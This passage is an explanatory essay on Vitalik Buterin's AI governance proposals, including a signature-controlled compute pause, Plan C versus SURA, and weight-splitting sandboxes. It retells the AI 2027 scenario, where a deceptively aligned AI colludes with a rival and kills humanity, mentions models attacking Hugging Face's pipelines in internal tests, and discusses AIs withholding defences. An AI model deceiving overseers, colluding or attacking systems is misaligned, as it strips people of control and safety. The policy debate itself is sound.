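Buterin admits that the soft pause has holes and regards it as a stopgap, because he expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years. Recent evidence suggests that home computers may catch up sooner in many abilities. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced AI by a year or less on several measures, according to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Among open-weight models of any size, the gap has been four months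 since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If these trends continued, then by the end of a two-year pause, home computers, which the scheme deliberately exempts, would be able to do whatever the leading models could do at its start.

They might not continue, because researchers also need a lot of computing power to train and test small models. Test scores also don't show that a superintelligence would fit on a graphics card. But the danger that prompted the pause could spread during the pause, especially if somebody had already published or stolen the dangerous model.

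The pause would also hurt many people who have nothing to do with the danger. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the leading labs at Google and Meta) together had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest went to uses such as recommender systems, biology, robotics and smaller language models. Even if those five had shut down completely, at least 40 percentage points of a 90% cut would have had to come from everyone else. Buterin's claim that the scheme does little harm applies to the years before anyone uses it. He doesn't estimate how much harm a pause would do.

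Restarting could be dangerous too. The scheme stops machines from running but not factories from making more of them. If production continued at the 2025 pace, the stock would be nine times larger after two years, and one set of signatures would turn it all on at once. Buyers would probably not pay for so many idle chips, so the increase would be smaller. A gradual restart would still be safer, but the signatures can only turn on all the machines or none.

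### The answer to Bernie Sanders

On 16 December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed a national moratorium on building data centres, citing the effects of unregulated AI on jobs and on children's development. He was probably the first member of Congress to endorse one, according to *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025).

Buterin responded on X the next day with a list of arguments for and against. Brenda's *Vitalik* (2026) reproduces part of the list. The first argument in favour was "slowdown gud". One argument against the moratorium was that it would be more useful to build toward a "pause button" that could cut computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a more critical moment. He also thought that companies could easily get around a moratorium. But he liked that the proposal might start a discussion about treating very large clusters differently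 from consumer hardware. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) also reports that he supported this distinction.

Some coverage made Buterin sound more hostile to a slowdown than the list does. Basu's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* reports that he disagreed with Sanders and wanted emergency controls rather than a slowdown now. The list is more mixed and includes slowing down as a benefit.

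Sanders's moratorium and Buterin's soft pause are closer in size than they look. If the whole world stopped adding AI chips for two years while the stock would otherwise have tripled annually, it would end up with 89% less computing power than it would have had. Buterin's switch would take a week rather than two years. Sanders's moratorium would also apply only in the United States, so companies could build elsewhere, though Congress could pass it without other countries' agreement. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause new American data centres until national safeguards were in place (Daly 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*).

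### Pausing and pacing in late 2026

Slowing AI down had become a much more mainstream idea by autumn 2026. In July the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI's future, published Plan A, which would stretch the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so", as one of its authors told Axios (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026). Countries would enforce the plan's limits on growth by trading permits for computing power, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Unlike Buterin's switch, permits can be tightened or loosened gradually.

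Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two spent on making AI safe could now greatly reduce the risk. This supports Buterin's view of the value of one or two extra years and his preference for saving the pause for a critical moment.

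But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He wants to keep export controls on China while seeking cooperation on safety. He also proposes waiting periods of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones.

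Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates for the AI Futures Project that such waiting periods would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both figures are very uncertain, but Buterin's soft pause of one or two years is clearly a much stronger measure than Amodei's.

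Lifland would still consider it too weak. He thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. Buterin's switch might be enough if Amodei is right about how much a year or two could achieve. But if Lifland is right, the three bodies would have to refuse to sign for far longer than Buterin intended, and smaller machines would catch up in the meantime.

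Lifland also favours caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research. These would not affect hospitals and online shops, but somebody would have to check what the machines were doing. Under Buterin's scheme, they would have to check only whether a machine has the device, which suits his dislike of surveillance.

Buterin's proposal has the most to offer this debate on the question of who decides. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of Anthropic's main rivals, responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race. Under the signature scheme, no company or single government could keep its own machines running through a pause. Many people would also distrust the three bodies. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*,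 common objections to Plan A include that controls on computing power amount to authoritarianism and that America or China would never agree.

There is no public evidence that any government or company has built such a worldwide switch. In December 2025 Buterin was still writing about "building toward" it. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes a more modest step, a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents.

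## Buterin's replies to AI 2027 and to Plan C

Buterin wants liability and the soft pause to buy time for better defences. Buying time only helps if widely shared defences can hold against powerful AI, which is d/acc's central claim. He has defended this claim in two later essays. In the first, from July 2025, he responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years and may kill everyone. In the second, from November 2026, he responds to the essayist Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, on a strategy known as Plan C.

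### The AI 2027 scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Alexander and others in April 2025. In the story, a leading American company automates its own research, and AI becomes superhuman in 2027. The story has two endings. In one, the company slows down, and by 2030 Americans live in something like a utopia. In the other, it keeps racing against China with an AI that only pretends to share human aims. That AI makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and a single system, Consensus-1, succeeds them both. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons, waits until they have infected nearly everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray.

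Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits *AI 2027* with predicting how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026, though Alexander, who writes that blog, is not a neutral judge. In *AI 2040*, a newer scenario from the same team, the AI Futures Project, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments act decisively.

*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) republishes Buterin's reply with comments. Buterin expects slower progress than the scenario depicts, but his main complaint is that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. The scenario also has medicine curing cancer and even ageing by 2029, and he argues that a world that can do that can also protect itself much better than today's.

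### Biology, software and persuasion

Buterin would defend against engineered diseases by combining cleaner indoor air, tests that detect infection within hours, and ways of strengthening the immune system. He guesses that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt quarantine by 3 and stronger immunity by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Someone with measles, one of the most contagious diseases, infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. With that reduction, they would infect at most one other person, and the outbreak would stop growing. Constant genetic sequencing of the environment would also make it hard for a new pathogen to spread unnoticed.

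The total of 18 assumes that everyone adopts all three measures. If each one covered only a random half of all transmission, the factors would fall to 1.6, 1.5 and 1.2, and the total to about 2.9, so measles would still spread easily. An AI could also design a pathogen that is more contagious than measles or doesn't travel by air.

Buterin is more confident about software. Attackers will find many bugs if only they have a superhuman bug-finder, but if everyone has one, developers can run it before they release their code and leave little for attackers to find. He expects some bugs to survive, because people's intentions are complicated and much software isn't worth securing to the highest standard. He thinks neither reason applies to the systems that keep people alive. He admits this is more optimistic than the mainstream view among security experts.

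His answer to superhuman persuasion is similar. Buterin argues that each person should have their own AI to analyse what they are told and warn them of manipulation. It could help even if it were somewhat weaker than the manipulator's AI. He concedes that getting everyone to use such tools within a few years would be very difficult, but thinks it might be enough if politicians, officials and key programmers had them.

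If defence is this strong, there is less reason to help one trustworthy country or company win the race and then police everyone else. Governments should also be wary of rules that keep good AI away from defenders. Buterin still thinks superintelligence would be safer if it came later, so the essay does not argue for racing. It advises improving the world's defences against disease, hacking and manipulation, which would be useful even if *AI 2027* is wrong.

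### Who would build the defences?

According to *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, Kokotajlo agreed that a longer timeline would leave room for more defensive technology, and challenged Buterin to write his own scenario. The challenge is fair, because although Buterin shows that several steps in AI 2027 could fail, an AI that expected the pathogens to fail could try something else. By 2030 in that scenario, Consensus-1 already controls a vast robot economy it could use.

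A more serious problem is that AI would design most of the new defences. If the best AIs were all working together against people, as they are in the story, they could withhold or weaken any defence that would stop them. Buterin's argument therefore depends on there being several strong AIs that don't collude, and on no developer getting far ahead of the others.

Buterin himself gave a reason they might not stay close in an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. He said that ordinary exponential growth preserves the ratio between a leader and a follower, but that faster-than-exponential growth widens it. Suppose one AI starts 10% ahead of another. If both grow at the same fixed rate, the leader is still 10% ahead a year later. Now suppose that each AI's growth rate rises in proportion to its ability, and that the follower starts out growing at a rate of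 100% a year. After about eleven months, the follower is 10 times as capable as it was at the start, but the leader is 11 times as capable as the follower. Nobody knows whether AI will grow like this, but if it did, the defender's "slightly weaker" AI would not stay slightly weaker for long.

### Attack and defence in late 2026

The pessimists can now cite an actual AI attack on a company. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face's data pipelines during internal tests.

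But one incident can't show how often such attacks would succeed, or how often a company with a good AI of its own would notice the intruder and cut it off. Buterin's argument is about the second case, where both sides have strong AI.

Cheap attacks would help both attackers and defenders. As an invented example, suppose an AI could attempt a full break-in for $200. A hospital could then run one on itself every month for $2,400 a year and learn where its weaknesses are. Fixing them would cost far more, and an attacker needs only one weakness that the hospital has missed or not yet fixed.

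The best evidence for Buterin's side is AI's new skill at mathematical proof. Formal verification means proving, in a form that a computer can check, that a program does what its specification says. This used to be extremely laborious. Gerwin Klein and colleagues' 2009 verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, took around 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of major theorems, so verifying software should take far less work. Buterin has urged developers to put the time AI saves them into testing, formal verification and multiple implementations, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin says AI vibe coding prototyped the 2030 Ethereum plan*.

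Proving a theorem is easier in one respect than securing a company, because mathematicians have already stated precisely what they want to prove. For a payroll system, someone has to write the specification first, and the proof doesn't cover anything the specification overlooks. A proof also doesn't stop an employee from giving away a password. Most of the world's code has no such proof, and replacing it will take years.

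Cryptography may soon test how fast defenders can move. In early December, American security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that eight companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The defence exists, but the world has to install it in time. For now, Buterin is more convincing about where computer security could end up than about the years before then.

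### Plan C

Anyone who thinks those years are the most dangerous may prefer to have a careful company in front, which is the idea behind Plan C. The name comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts strategies by how much political will they require and how much time they gain for safety work.

| Plan | Who makes it possible | Time or resources for safety |
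|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, by securing a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, by using its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team in a company with little interest in safety | A limited share of the company's computing power |

Alexander uses the plan labels more loosely. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander's *Against SURA* uses Plan A for every plan that works towards a global pause and Plan C for everything else. Greenblatt's Plan B therefore falls under Plan C. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", is the view that worried AI companies should stop even if their rivals don't, and that worried employees should resign and warn the public.

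Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, published on 28 November, summarises Plan C in four steps:

1. The companies that take safety seriously race to widen their lead over those that don't.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the others catch up.

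EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes a more ambitious version, in which the leaders also push for a worldwide halt and later share the gains.

### Alexander's case

Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments. His second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He defends racing only if both fail. He compares SURA to asking Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or asking one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace (2026) quotes this part of his reply to Buterin at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*.

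The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) adds in *Three Points About AI Safety* that safety takes money and time, which a company can spare only if it has a lead. He argues that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not influence it.

The strength of the argument depends on how much safer the careful company is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a global pause, and that humanity's chance of surviving is 95% with a pause, 70% without one if a careful company leads, and 50% without one if a careless company leads. Supporting the careful company then gives a 75% chance of survival overall. If its staff all quit in protest and a careless rival took the lead, the protest would have to raise the chance of a pause from 20% to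 about 56% to match that. If the careful company's lead gave only a 55% chance of survival, the protest would have to raise the chance of a pause to only about 29%.

The difference may be small. The safety-minded company has to get far enough ahead to stop and do the work. Greenblatt's Plan C requires a lead of at least two months, but CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than one. The research plan for using such a lead is also unfinished. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* quotes the roadmap's description of itself as "a very rough draft".

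Ben Pace rejects the Ukraine comparison and offers another, in which a drug cartel is preparing to overthrow the Mexican government and a second militia decides to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace thinks the government should arrest both. Unlike Alexander's examples, this one includes the danger that the careful company's own project poses to everyone else.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes an option between racing and surrender, in which a company could stop its own capability research, move the staff to safety and products, and resume the research if its rivals didn't follow. This answers much of Alexander's objection, because the company gives up only a little time. With a lead of less than a month, though, it could lose first place even in a short trial.

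Mowshowitz accepts that people should prepare in case a global pause fails, and considers this Alexander's best point. But he expects moderate forms of SURA to do more good than harm, even for Plan C.

### Buterin's objections

Buterin's moral objection draws on Alexander's own writing from the 2010s, which Buterin has admired since his teens. Alexander argued then for "asymmetric weapons", such as honest debate, which work better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin puts racing for a decisive lead in the same category as violence, because every company can tell itself that it is the good one. He finds Plan C more thoughtful than open calls for American dominance, but thinks it amounts to the same thing in practice.

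Buterin's practical objection to Plan C concerns distrust. If several laboratories follow it, each may see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat, and the race among these careful companies will look much like the one they wanted to prevent. According to EconoTimes, Buterin also doubts that the winner could stay in control under such pressure.

He also fears that a few executives and officials would end up making decisions for the whole world. Companies may promise to share the wealth, but people outside their home country would have no legally binding claim to it, as EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports. Alexander could accept all of this and still reply that a bad distribution of power is better than extinction, so Buterin has to argue that there are other ways to avoid extinction.

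### His alternatives

The most familiar approach is d/acc, which would spread defensive AI tools so widely that nobody has a decisive advantage. It has the same problems as the July essay, above all the need for quick adoption.

Buterin's most unusual suggestion is a "transparent sandbox", which would split a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, among several countries. If three countries each held a third of the model's layers, every calculation would have to pass through all three, so any of them could stop the model by refusing to take part. Each of the three signatories would have a similar power under the soft pause.

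Such a model would also be slow. If the sites were 10,000 kilometres apart, a signal would need about 0.15 seconds to go round all three, and it would have to make that trip for every token (a word or part of a word) the model writes. A chain of reasoning 100,000 tokens long would take more than four hours. People who want time to watch a dangerous AI may consider this an advantage. The harder problem is making sure the company that trained the model hasn't kept a complete copy.

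Open weights work in the opposite way, since everyone gets a complete copy. Buterin sympathises with the Chinese and other laboratories that publish their models, because this reduces the closed companies' advantage and lets more people build defences. The engineer Jake Gold goes further. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) proposes requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public, and argues that this would slow the race.

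Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open weights, but that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should pass mandatory safety tests. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, replies that this amounts to a ban. Mowshowitz expects AI to gain abilities that people had not considered in advance, and thinks some could be terrifying if closed American models didn't have a large lead. That lead may be short, and if open models stay about four months behind, then four months after a closed model can break into well-protected networks, anyone with enough hardware may be able to run an open model that can do the same, and remove its safeguards. Defenders would have the open model too, but they would need to have used those four months to prepare. Even CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, which credits open models with preventing concentrated power, says they require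 robust defences against misuse.

A company cannot take back weights it has published, so no group of countries could later split or switch off that model. Buterin's proposals are compatible only if they apply to different models. Somebody would have to decide which models defenders can cope with, so that those could have open weights and the rest could go in the sandbox.

International oversight could provide that decision, and cryptography could help the overseers trust what a company shows them. Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, points out that outsiders can't currently confirm that the model a company tested is the one it released. In *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, Tang (2026) compares this with operating systems, where each component is identified by a hash, a short digital fingerprint. If a company published a model's hash before testing, inspectors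 could confirm that they had the right model, because any later change to the weights would produce a different hash. They would still need tests good enough to tell whether the model was safe.
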